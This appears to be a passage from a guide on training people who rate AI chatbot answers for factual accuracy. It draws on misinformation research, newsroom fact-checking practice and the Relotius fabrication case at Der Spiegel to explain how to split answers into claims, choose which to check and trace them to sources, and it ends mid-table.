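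### When searching makes people more wrong

A more serious objection is that looking things up can mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to establish which were false. In one experiment, encouraging people to search online raised the share who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30%. In another, people judged an article before being encouraged to search, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

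In the last experiment, the researchers used a browser extension to record what Google returned. People who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for a true article. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison can't prove that the unreliable sites caused the mistakes, because people with different habits may also get different results.

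People's search terms made a large difference to their results. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable results, but 63% of searches with both words returned at least one. Reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it leads mostly to sites that share the article's view.

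However, the participants received only an instruction to search, with no training in click restraint or lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues describe lessons in lateral reading as an interesting response that deserves further testing. The German trial, which did teach people how to search, found no sign that the training backfired.

The effect of searching without training may also depend on the material. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The fact-checkers in Aslett and colleagues' experiments agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), so some of the "false" articles were debatable. When the researchers kept only articles whose label did not depend on one fact-checker's vote, searching still tended to raise belief in false ones, but the effect was no longer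 significant in two of four experiments.

Even so, "look it up" is poor advice without some guidance on how. Copying a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine is much like pasting in a headline. The results may be pages that repeat the wording, possibly including the one the chatbot took the claim from. Aslett and colleagues did not study AI text, but it would be sensible to teach raters to search for the subject of a claim in neutral words.

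### Distrust of Wikipedia and established outlets

Lateral reading also depends on having other sources to consult. Courses usually send people to Wikipedia, fact-checking sites and established news outlets, which some people distrust. *Influence of Political Orientation on Civic Online Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper on 364 American college students, found that liberal students and those with no political affiliation used Wikipedia more after a course, while conservatives did not. All the groups did about equally well on multiple-choice questions about lateral reading, but only the liberal students used it more when evaluating online material.

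So the conservative students seem to have understood the method without adopting it. Distrust of Wikipedia would not explain why the unaffiliated students, who used Wikipedia more, also showed no gain in lateral reading. It also does not fit Brodsky and colleagues' finding that the trained students who later read laterally had trusted Wikipedia less at the outset than those who did not. Some real gains may also have been too small to detect with 364 students divided by political orientation.

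The method doesn't require faith in Wikipedia, which partly answers the objection. Fact-checkers often use an entry only to find the original reporting, and someone who distrusts one newspaper can look for the same fact in another. This works for facts such as who founded an organisation, but less well for deciding which outlets deserve trust. There, a company would have to decide which sources its raters may rely on. If it lets them choose, raters with different politics may reach different verdicts on the same answer, even after taking the course.

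### What this implies for training raters

The case for practising on live websites is fairly good. In Fendt and colleagues' analysis, courses that used the open internet had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.38 for courses without digital technology, though this difference too was significant only at the 10% level. A trainee who works from screenshots or a prepared set of pages never has to choose search terms or deal with bad results, which is where people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments went wrong. For raters, live material would mean real AI answers, including some with errors that the trainers already know about.

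Courses without a human trainer did about as well as ordinary classes (g of 0.46 and 0.45), so training need not be expensive, which matters to a company with thousands of contractors. Longer training seems to help, however. Among the lateral reading studies, g rose by about 0.10 with every additional 100 minutes. University graduates gained the most, with an average of 0.78, but this figure comes from only six results and is a weak basis for deciding whom to hire.

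Repetition and refreshers make sense because single short sessions have shown so little lasting effect. Nygren and Efimova recommend spacing lessons out and having learners recall the method from memory, though they tested neither in their study. Raters would have more opportunity to practise than students, since they judge answers every working day. But they will practise whatever the job rewards, and under a tight time limit that may be guessing.

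To learn whether the training worked, a company would need to check what raters searched for and whether their verdicts were right. A quiz would not be enough, because conservative students passed one without changing how they worked. A company with thousands of raters could also run a better trial than most schools can. It could train a random half, wait three months, and compare both halves on answers with known errors.

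## How newsrooms check a text before and after publication

Besides finding out who runs a website, professional fact-checkers list the facts in a text, compare each one with the evidence, record the results and get mistakes corrected. Newsrooms have different procedures for this work before and after publication.

### The annotated copy

Pre-publication checking usually starts when the writer and editor have agreed on a nearly final draft. The writer gives the checker an *annotated copy*, which is the draft with a note beside each fact giving its source, along with the supporting documents, interview recordings and contact details. The Science Writer's *Fact-Based Reporting and Annotating Guide* requires writers to annotate every fact, including scenes they witnessed themselves. For direct quotations, The Open Notebook's *Sample Annotation for Fact-Checking* also gives the timestamp in the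 recording, so the checker doesn't have to listen to the whole interview.

The notes save time and expose statements that have no source, but they depend on the writer's cooperation. For *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) surveyed editors at 79 outlets that cover science. Among the outlets with dedicated checkers, 68% gave writers written guidance on preparing a draft for checking, but at least nine editors said that the quality of the preparation varied greatly between writers.

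When a writer's notes are missing, the checker has to find sources independently, as a rater does with an AI answer that has no links. An answer with links looks more like an annotated draft, but the links may not show where the chatbot found each fact, whereas an honest writer's notes do.

### From the marked draft to the corrections

The checker reads the draft once to understand it and then marks everything checkable. A former checker of fitness magazines recalls in Nieman Storyboard (2025) that every verifiable fact or quotation on the printed manuscript had a highlighter mark. Juneja and Mitra interviewed 26 people who worked in fact-checking for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), and those employed by publishers as checkers said that one line usually contains several facts, down to the spelling of a name.

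Checkers skipped only the writer's opinions and quotations from reputable experts. They also examined vague statements, because a sentence that nobody can check may still mislead. One checker argued at length with a writer over the line that America was more divided than ever, asking what source could establish it. Checkers try to get such lines changed or removed.

Most of the checkers looked first for the article's central ideas, since an error there would cast doubt on the whole piece. Those with strict deadlines then started with whatever would take longest, such as a request for government records. Another checker, who had more time, started with the claims that were certainly wrong.

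For each fact, checkers prefer a *primary source*, the document, recording, data or person that the fact originally comes from. For someone's death this might be the death certificate, and for a research finding the published study. Each retelling can introduce an error that later retellings may copy. If the writer relied on a doubtful source, checkers usually look for three or four others.

A single sentence shows how this works. Suppose a draft reads: "Magnesium tablets help adults fall asleep 40 minutes sooner, says Helen Marsh, director of the Harrowgate Sleep Institute." The writer's notes cite an interview with Marsh and the institute's own trial. The checker's record might look like this:

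| Words in the draft | Where the checker looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Helen Marsh, director" | Phone call to Marsh | Correct |
| "says Helen Marsh" | Interview recording | Correct: she said 40 minutes |
| "40 minutes" | Results of the trial | Wrong: the trial found 14 minutes |
| "adults" | Trial's description of its patients | Too broad: all were over 65 |
| "Harrowgate Sleep Institute" | Newspaper report | Name correct, but add that a tablet manufacturer funds it |

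The recording is a primary source for what Marsh said, but it is poor evidence of how well the tablets work. A newsroom that didn't check the claims in experts' quotations would have printed the wrong figure.

A checker who uses only the writer's sources can confirm that the article reports them correctly and still miss that the writer chose them badly. Katie Palmer, then a senior editor at Wired, told Borel and colleagues that "it's so easy to find anything to support any conclusion". She wanted checkers to ask whether a study was an anomaly or agreed with decades of other research.

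Checkers often also call the people in an article, and newsrooms disagree about how much to tell them. Nineteen editors in the same study did not let anyone show unpublished text to sources, so their checkers had to phrase the facts as questions. Heidi Schultz, a checker at National Geographic, thought paraphrasing caused misunderstandings and made people defensive. The ban presumably stops people from rewriting what they said but makes checks of technical material somewhat less accurate.

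At the end, the checker sends the writer and editor a list of errors, with evidence and suggested wording. Either may object, and the editor normally has the last word. One checker whom Juneja and Mitra interviewed kept each claim in its own spreadsheet row, coloured to show whether the claim was pending, verified or incorrect. A record like this lets a colleague take over halfway or repeat a doubtful check. If it also includes the corrections the editor rejected, the newsroom can later tell whether the checker missed an error or the editor left it in.

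In the strictest version of this procedure, the checker has had no part in writing or editing the article. A writer who has spent weeks on a story may be attached to the narrative or trust a source too much. According to Borel's tip sheet *Fact-checking 101*, the checker's job includes asking whether the individual facts add up to a reasonable truth, which is hard to judge in one's own work.

### Who does the checking at magazines and daily papers

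Borel's *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking* distinguishes a magazine model, a newspaper model and a hybrid. In the magazine model, a separate checker goes through the text line by line. Daily papers rarely have time for this, so the reporter is responsible for the facts, an editor questions anything doubtful, and a copy editor may confirm names, dates and figures. Outlets with a hybrid model reserve separate checkers for long or legally risky stories.

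Only 34% of the outlets in the 2018 survey assigned fact-checking to dedicated checkers, and another 15% assigned it to copy editors. Most of the others left it to writers, editors or both. Many editors who used the newspaper model described their method as a "sniff test" or "gut check", in which they looked something up only if it sounded wrong. An experienced editor may catch many errors this way, but not those that sound right, which are common in AI answers.

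The magazine model is slow. Discover Magazine allowed its checkers three to four hours for an item of 235 words and up to 25 hours for a feature of 3,100. Even at the feature's faster pace, a 500-word text would take about four hours, compared with the 15 minutes one of Google's raters had. Editors put checkers' average pay at about $28 an hour, so checking the feature would cost roughly $700. They most often said they limited checks for lack of money. One editor wanted to hire a full-time checker, but the company first asked for clearer evidence that this would bring in more money.

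Of the 35 science checkers in the survey, 87% had no science degree. Among outlets that used checkers, 61% gave them no written guidelines and 57% gave them no training. So people can do this job without being specialists, which is perhaps encouraging for companies that employ raters, but the survey did not measure how many errors the checkers caught. The checkers also had hours for each text, notes from the writer and experts they could call.

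### Checking a claim already in circulation

A published fact-check starts without an annotated copy. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) draws on studies by the journalism researcher Lucas Graves and others to divide the workflow into four steps: selecting a claim, collecting evidence, deciding on a verdict and writing the article. Much of this work is manual. Micallef, Armacost and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers for *True or False* (2022) and found that the manual labour made it hard to do more fact-checking.

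The fact-checkers whom Juneja and Mitra interviewed had to convince an editor that a claim was worth checking and explain how they would investigate it. Editors considered how prominent the speaker was, how many people the claim might mislead and how much harm it could do. They turned down opinions and claims that no record could settle. They also avoided posts that hardly anyone had shared, because a fact-check might bring them more attention. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a more formal method for forecasting the immediate and cumulative harm of a false claim. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying it out since 2024.

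This selection has a large effect on the results. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), 39 organisations rated only 8% of 115,952 claims true. Among the 26 that had published at least 500 checks, the median share rated true was 1.1%. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they already suspect, and probably drop some that turn out to be true. The share of true claims is much higher in AI answers. Even in Niwa and colleagues' sample, about four in five of the claims that the annotators could settle were true. A rater who approached every claim with a fact-checker's suspicion would be wrong most of the time, and one who had got used to finding true claims might stop looking for false ones.

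Once an editor approves the claim, the fact-checker saves a copy of the page, since people often delete false statements after someone challenges them. The fact-checker then looks for where the claim first appeared and in what context. In one case, checkers found the footage that a video clip had left out because a reader's comment under the clip linked to the full recording. If they had examined only the clip, they could have confirmed that it was genuine and still misunderstood what had happened.

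Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* describes how its researchers check a claim. They first work out what the speaker meant, including the assumption behind the words, because people can use correct figures to make a misleading point. Unless the source is obvious, they then try to contact the speaker and ask for evidence. This is fair to the speaker, who may also know of data the researchers have missed. They collect a range of other evidence, preferring data tables and legal documents to press releases, and consult experts when they need help finding or understanding it.

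Fact-checkers do not always agree on a verdict, and organisations differ in how they express it. Some use a five-point scale from false to true, and the Washington Post awards up to four "Pinocchios". Full Fact gives no ratings, because many claims are neither simply true nor false but lack vital context. Instead, it puts a written conclusion at the top of the article. That works well for readers, but a developer training a model on thousands of judgements needs something easier to count.

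Another person then reviews the article. At Full Fact, a second researcher does this, and the director may also read the article if the subject is politically sensitive. Several of the organisations in Juneja and Mitra's study used two or three rounds of editing, with a different editor for each. One editor read every draft three times before changing anything, and sent it back if the evidence did not support the verdict. The finished article links to its sources so that readers can repeat the investigation. The links also let the reviewer check the evidence directly instead of relying on the first checker's account of it.

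### Correcting mistakes

An error is easier to correct before readers have seen it, because after publication somebody has to admit to it. Full Fact asks politicians and journalists to correct the record when they are wrong, and applies the same rule to itself by updating its own articles and marking the change. Organisations that sign the code of the International Fact-Checking Network also commit to an open corrections policy and to transparency about their sources, methods and funding.

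A policy alone does not get errors corrected, however. All the outlets that Borel and colleagues asked said they published corrections as quickly as possible, but one journalist recalled editors who had fixed errors without telling readers. The researchers also cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97% of errors went uncorrected. Few outlets reported keeping a list of their corrections, and without one it is hard for a newsroom to tell which writers or kinds of fact cause most of its mistakes.

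### How Claas Relotius got past Der Spiegel's checkers

The news magazine Der Spiegel has by far the largest checking department of any publication in Germany, with about 80 staff, about 50 of whom verify articles. From 2014 to 2018 it nevertheless published invented scenes, people and quotations by Claas Relotius, a reporter who won about 40 journalism prizes. He wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website, not all of which contained fabrications. Juan Moreno, a freelance colleague who had shared an assignment with him, exposed him in late 2018. The magazine set up a commission of inquiry and published its findings as *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). Two of the three members held senior posts at Der Spiegel, and Relotius refused to speak to them, but the report severely criticizes the magazine's failings.

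Relotius specialised in reportage, a narrative form that relies on what the reporter has seen and heard. Checkers work by comparing a text with its sources, and for many of his scenes the only source was Relotius. The magazine's rules also required less verification for descriptions of places and social settings in reportage than for news. He took advantage of this by asking checkers to look again at minor points and telling them not to bother with others, which he said he had from the local police. When a detail was impossible to verify or contradicted other evidence, he said he had seen it himself or read the files on the spot.

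There is some reason to trust a reporter's eyewitness account, since the reporter may have been there. A chatbot cannot have been there, so if an AI answer describes a scene in vivid detail and gives no source, a rater has no reason to make the exception that Der Spiegel made for reportage.

However, some of the false details were easy to check. In 2015 a reader used Google to find mistakes in a story about an Englishwoman who had kept a First World War grenade as a vase. The woman and the grenade were real, but Relotius had apparently copied the most dramatic details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the grenade was still live. Several papers carried the same errors, so a second paper's report would not have corroborated the first. The reader emailed the editor-in-chief, and the email also went to the head of Relotius's section, but nobody replied or asked the checking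 department to investigate.

The article that led to Relotius's exposure described a militia on the American side of the Mexican border. Moreno searched American media and found that the New York Times had given a different name for the man Relotius called "Chris Jaeger". He later travelled to Arizona and filmed the man, Chris Maloof, who said he did not know Relotius. Maloof also showed the backs of his hands, which did not have the tattoos described in the article. A phone call to Maloof before publication would probably have exposed the fabrication. Der Spiegel's normal procedure apparently did not include such calls, since the commission proposed collecting people's phone numbers as part of a more thorough check.

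The department's organisation made matters worse. Most of its checkers specialised in a subject, but one man, with a half-time assistant, checked all the reportage from Relotius's section, wherever it was set. He seldom consulted the specialists. His colleagues noticed that the manuscripts he checked had unusually few corrections, but he settled so much in conversation that they could not tell what he had verified. When Moreno sent him a warning about the militia story, he replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author.

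After the scandal, the department checked all of Relotius's articles again and found many factual errors that this checker had missed. Noticing enough of them might have aroused suspicion. The head of the department concluded that very careful work could have exposed the fabrications, but only if the checkers had doubted Relotius's assurances. The checkers also sometimes had only four hours for a long article, while reporters could spend weeks on one.

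The department's reputation may even have protected Relotius, since a second check adds little if the person doing it relies on the first. In 2017, colleagues from Spiegel TV found a boy whom Relotius had written about in Iraq and noticed that his name, his prison and his wishes for the future did not match the article. They accepted Relotius's explanations and did not investigate further, partly because they assumed that the department had checked the story.

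The editors also mishandled Moreno's evidence. They passed his email to Relotius and asked for a written reply, and Relotius used the time to invent more support for his story. This later included a doctored email from a militia leader's wife. Asking a claimant for evidence is useful only if somebody then verifies it. Two weeks after Moreno's first warning, Der Spiegel printed a cover story with passages by Relotius from Kiribati, a Pacific island state he had never visited.

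The commission also found articles by other writers that contained no invented scenes but still misled readers. One reporter described a long search in the Amazon for an eccentric German, ending with a chance meeting in a shopping centre. He left out that he had already met the man by chance on the first day, before the search began. Both meetings took place, so a line-by-line check of the people and events could have passed the article even though its plot was false.

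The commission's proposals included a weekly random draw to select an article for extended checking, for which the author would hand over notes, photographs, recordings and contact details. Another draw would select an article to go unchecked, so that writers would stop relying on the checking department to find their mistakes. Reporters would have to prove that they had visited the places they described, and important factual claims would need two independent sources. The department would refuse drafts without an annotated copy, a years-old rule that writers had not always followed. Complaints about errors would go to the head of the section or the checking department instead of the author.

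## Splitting an AI answer into claims and deciding which to check

Someone rating an AI answer needs to start by listing its claims, as a newsroom checker does when marking up a draft. A single verdict on the whole answer can't show that four statements are right and a fifth is wrong. Each claim should be worded so that another person can check it without having read the answer.

### Turning a paragraph into claims

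Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to swim in Lake Orrin, an invented lake, and the chatbot replies:

> Lake Orrin is the cleanest lake in the county. In summer 2023, 92% of the council's water samples from the north beach met the bathing standard. Bacteria levels have fallen since 2019 because the town closed an old sewage outlet. The mayor, Anna Reyes, has called the lake "safe for everyone". Swimming is free, lifeguards are on duty daily until 6 p.m., and the views are lovely.

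This short paragraph contains nine claims:

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Orrin is the cleanest lake in the county | Superlative | Results for all the county's lakes on one measure |
| In summer 2023, 92% of the council's water samples from the north beach met the bathing standard | Number, date | The council's results for that summer |
| Bacteria levels in Lake Orrin have fallen since 2019 | Trend | Results from 2019 onwards |
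| The town closed an old sewage outlet into Lake Orrin | Event | Council records |
| The closure caused the fall in bacteria | Cause | A study that considered other explanations |
| Anna Reyes is the mayor | May have changed | The town's website |
| Reyes called the lake "safe for everyone" | Quotation | A recording or full text of her remarks |
| Swimming in the lake is free | May have changed | Current charges |
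| Lifeguards are on duty at the lake every day until 6 p.m. | May have changed | This season's timetable |

The remark about the views is an opinion, so it is left out. The words "into Lake Orrin" in the fourth claim are not in the answer, but any reader would infer them.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes three tests for a list of claims extracted from a text. Every claim must follow from the original text. Together, the claims must cover everything verifiable in the text. Each claim must also make sense on its own while keeping the meaning it had in context.

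Some sentences can't be reliably split into claims because they can be read in two ways. If an answer credits AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have made both advances or only one. Metropolitansky and Larson's software sets a sentence aside when the context doesn't settle which reading is right. A rater has no writer to ask, so they can only report the ambiguity as a fault in the answer.

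Deciding which sentences contain a factual claim takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. In the first practice round, their agreement was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72. Raters who never discuss their disagreements will probably start from different lists of claims.

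### Claims that are too small or too large

A hurried rater might shorten the second claim to "92% of water samples met the bathing standard". A search could then find a figure of 70% for 2025, or for another beach, and the rater would mark a correct statement as false.

An extracted claim can lose important context and still look complete. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes John Smith supporting government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations." A checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation of AI or health care may wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

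Splitting can also remove a hedge or the name of a source, a problem that *CREDENCE* (2026) reports for a common automated method. If "Reyes called the lake safe" becomes "the lake is safe", the rater is checking a different claim. Pronouns can also make a claim impossible to check on its own. *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the actor.

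The opposite mistake is to leave a claim too large. If the rater treats the whole sentence about bacteria as one claim, a newspaper report on the outlet's closure may seem to confirm it, even if the report does not mention bacteria. Automated checkers also make this mistake. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), they repeatedly approved statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

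Each claim should make one assertion and keep its date, its place and the people, things or conditions it covers. In doubtful cases, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest asking whether the missing context could change the verdict. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped to secure Bush's presidency needs no further detail, because only one court's decision fits that description.

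A checker can still reach a correct verdict from the wrong evidence. In one example, the original sentence called Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of an immigration policy. A checker given only the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" could confirm it from a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

Some claims have several conditions that are awkward to separate. An example in *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. The paper's method keeps the conditions attached to the central fact but scores each part, so an answer with only the year wrong gets two-thirds of the credit instead of none. On 157 AI-written biographies, this matched human scores better than judging each claim as a whole. But the human scores also counted small facts one by one, which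 favoured the method, and a wrong year can make a figure useless to the reader. It is probably more helpful for raters to note which part is wrong than to calculate partial credit.

### When further splitting stops helping

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into two claims, and that further splitting could produce the claim "California exists".

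*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested whether splitting claims into smaller ones improved automated fact-checking. In one experiment, the finest method split each claim from Wikipedia into about four parts. A weak checking model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) rose from 54.8% to 56.9%, while a stronger model's fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each extra one adds a chance of losing context or retrieving an unhelpful page.

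*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a claim helped significantly only when the software had separate evidence for each part. When the software reused the evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not help and often made the results worse. People may cope better than software with a vague claim, since they can look back at the answer. But a rater who splits a sentence into three claims and judges them all from one page has probably gained little.

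An answer can also mislead when all its claims are true. Suppose most people swim at Lake Orrin's south beach, where the water failed the tests. Every claim in the table could be correct, and the user would still get a false impression. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) classes this as a separate kind of failure, in which omitted context defeats a statement that otherwise has support. The paper's checking method does not solve the problem, so raters need to reread the whole answer after checking the parts.

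### Checking everything or choosing

Magazine checkers verify every fact, so they don't have to guess where the errors are, but people rating AI answers seldom have time for that. Raters can instead choose claims as a fact-check desk does, based on how much harm the claim could do if false, how many people it could reach, and how doubtful it seems.

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) describes how 16 professional fact-checkers chose what to check, using a search tool containing 4,542 tweets about COVID-19. They could use sliders to favour tweets that were verifiable, likely false, likely harmful or of public interest. Most seemed to work through these factors in order of importance, though the pattern was clear for only eight. Six said they looked for verifiable claims first. They tended to consider harm next and weigh it against public interest. Three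 fact-checkers from India put harm first, and one of them would respond even to a harmful opinion by publishing other views.

Raters can adopt some of this. They can save time by skipping claims nobody can verify, although harmful advice deserves a note even if it contains no checkable fact. Reach is harder to apply because a rater sees one answer to one person and can't tell how many others will get something similar. Raters can reasonably consider instead how much the user's question depends on the claim. If the user is asking about safety, for example, the water tests matter more than the price of a swim.

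Choosing which claims to check by whether they seem false is the least dependable approach. The participants, who were professionals looking at social media posts, rated likely false claims the hardest of the four kinds to find (3.7 out of 5 for ease, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others), though the difference from verifiable claims was not statistically significant. Loaded language in such posts sometimes indicates that a claim is false, but AI answers contain fewer clues of this kind.

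Harm is easier to reason about, but people disagree about it. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), veterinary students and practitioners rated how much harm a claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). A drug dose would rank high and the year of a study low. In the scoring formula, a claim rated 5 counts about fifty times as much as one rated 1. The annotators agreed less about harm (an alpha of 0.46) than about whether a source supported the claim (0.62). Raters with no shared profession would probably agree even less, so a company that wants them to choose which claims to check by harm should give them examples for each level.

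The work a check requires also matters. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among five criteria for screening articles, along with how checkable an article is, how much harm it could do, how authoritative its sources seem and how closely it resembles real journalism. The last two are of little use for choosing between claims in a single answer, because the whole answer has much the same style. But the work required can limit which claims a reader is able to check. The lifeguards' hours take a minute to look up, while finding out why bacteria levels fell could take all afternoon. *Attacks by Content* (2025) suggests spending less effort on checking low-stakes claims, which would leave more time for the others.

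### Kinds of claim to check first

Numbers and dates are good claims to check first, because a wrong digit doesn't make a sentence sound wrong and a source can often quickly confirm or correct it. Some of the fact-checkers Liu and colleagues observed had learned in their first training session to look for numerical statements. Comparisons between numbers need extra care, since both figures and the relation between them must be right. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that comparisons were among the hardest numerical claims for automated checkers.

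Checking a quotation also gives a definite answer if the rater can find the original. Liu and colleagues' participants wrote their own filters, two of which picked out statistics and quotations.

A causal statement can be false even when both of its facts are true. The town may have closed the outlet and the bacteria may have declined, but perhaps several dry summers caused the decline. Superlatives are hard to confirm but often easy to refute, since finding one cleaner lake is enough to show that a lake isn't the cleanest. A statement about an office-holder, a price, a law or opening hours may have been true when the chatbot's source was written but be out of date now.

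This list is a practical judgement, as none of these studies measured whether AI answers contain more errors in these kinds of claim. Niwa and colleagues found errors about as often in supplementary material as in direct answers. A claim's importance to the question is a good reason to check it, but important claims are apparently no more likely to be false than others.

### The chance of finding an error

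How much a rater misses by checking only some of the claims depends on how many are false. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, of which *m* are false, and the rater picks *k* at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only true claims, and so miss every error.

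If an answer has 20 claims and two are wrong, checking five at random gives a 45% chance of finding at least one error, and checking ten gives a 76% chance. The chance of finding both errors is 5% with five checks and 24% with ten. One error may be enough to reject an answer, but a rater who has to say how accurate it is needs to know about both.

Now suppose that eight of the 20 claims are high-risk and that both errors are among them. Checking five of those eight at random finds at least one error 89% of the time, with no more work than before.

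The 89% chance holds only if the rater has put both false claims in the high-risk group and recognises any false claim they check. The chance falls to 63% if only one false claim is in the group, and to zero if neither is. If false claims are no more common in the group than elsewhere, the chance averages 45%, the same as when picking from the whole answer. If the rater recognises only four out of five false claims they check, the 89% falls to 77%.

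Checking the claims that would do the most harm if wrong can be worthwhile even if they are no more likely to be wrong than the others, because the errors it finds matter more. To learn whether its high-risk claims are wrong more often, a company could have raters also check a few of the remaining claims at random, then compare the error rates over thousands of answers.

### How people choose in practice

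Ordinary users make similar choices without a formula. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 187 of whom used chatbots. About half (51%) said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. The 38% is probably too high, since some of that group also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically.

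A quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on the possible consequences of an error. They might check an answer for a university essay but not one about a piece of trivia. This resembles the fact-check desk's concern with harm. Several also relied on intuition, including one who wrote that when answers seemed strange, "I follow my gut instinct".

Intuition can catch a contradiction or an absurd figure. Ryser and colleagues recommend it as a quick filter, especially when people can't verify an answer, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. Experience with hallucinations may add to that confidence. Of the participants who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. They would not have noticed well-written errors, so they may have come to believe that errors usually look bad.

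In the example with 20 claims, suppose that both errors sound plausible and a rater checks the five claims that sound oddest. The rater then has no chance of finding an error, compared with a 45% chance if the five claims were picked at random. The figure of 92% for Lake Orrin's water samples, for example, would sound just as plausible if the council had actually reported 62%.

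## Tracing a claim to its source and judging the source

After choosing a claim to check, a rater has to find out where it comes from and whether that source is good enough. This takes both lateral reading and the newsroom checker's habit of going back to primary sources.

### The procedure for one claim

Suppose the claim is that in summer 2023, 92% of the council's water samples from Lake Orrin's north beach met the bathing standard. The chatbot has linked it to a page on a holiday website. The rater can proceed as follows:

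1. Open the cited page and find the passage. The rater searches the page for "92" instead of reading from the top, and notes the page's date. The only match is the sentence "92% of water samples passed in 2023."
2. Decide whether the passage supports the claim. It has the right percentage and year but doesn't mention the north beach or the council, so it supports only part of the claim.
3. Leave the page to learn who publishes it. A search for the site's name shows that it belongs to a company that rents out cottages by the lake. The company benefits if the water sounds clean, which is a reason to look further but doesn't make the figure wrong.
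4. Look for a more original source, or an independent one. The rater searches for the council's bathing-water results and finds a table for that summer. At the north beach, 46 of 50 samples met the standard, which is 92%.
5. Stop by a rule set in advance. The claim is about the council's own samples, so the council's table settles it.

If the page doesn't contain the claim at all, the rater doesn't need to investigate its publisher. They record that the citation fails and go straight to step 4, because the claim may still be true. They also start at step 4 when the answer cites nothing.

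A rater can reasonably stop after finding the original record that settles the claim. If there isn't one, two sources that don't depend on each other are enough, as long as no equally good source contradicts them. Der Spiegel's commission also proposed two sources for important claims. If the time allotted to the claim runs out first, the rater stops and records it as unsettled. For a trivial claim, such as the price of a swim, one decent and current source is probably enough.

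Step 2 often needs more than a yes or no. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used five labels to check the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. Their examples show the differences:

| Label | Meaning | Example from an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
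| Vague | The pages support the claim only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; the pages gave that time only for 2025 |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page gave 2023 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; the page described a loop around it without entering orbit |
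| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The researchers had an AI model apply these labels to 98,020 claims. Its labels matched human annotators' on 98 of 100 sampled claims. Of the 98,020 claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%. The total of 11.0% is probably too high, because the researchers didn't collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the total would be about 5.3%.

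Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category matched their sources, mainly because many were weather forecasts and the forecast pages had since updated. A rater who opens a link days after the chatbot wrote the answer can run into the same problem, so they should be slow to mark a claim as unsupported if the page changes often.

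Xu and colleagues also found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the claim. A rater therefore still needs to do step 3 when the passage matches the claim, and step 2 when the link leads to a respected newspaper.

### How SIFT fits the procedure

Many students already learn a similar method called SIFT. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, developed it from Wineburg and McGrew's research on fact-checkers, as a short list of things to do instead of a checklist of features to look for. Hundreds of research libraries in North America teach it, according to *SIFT*, a history of the project. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, describes the moves, which correspond to the steps above like this:

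| SIFT move | What the reader does | Step in the procedure |
|---|---|---|
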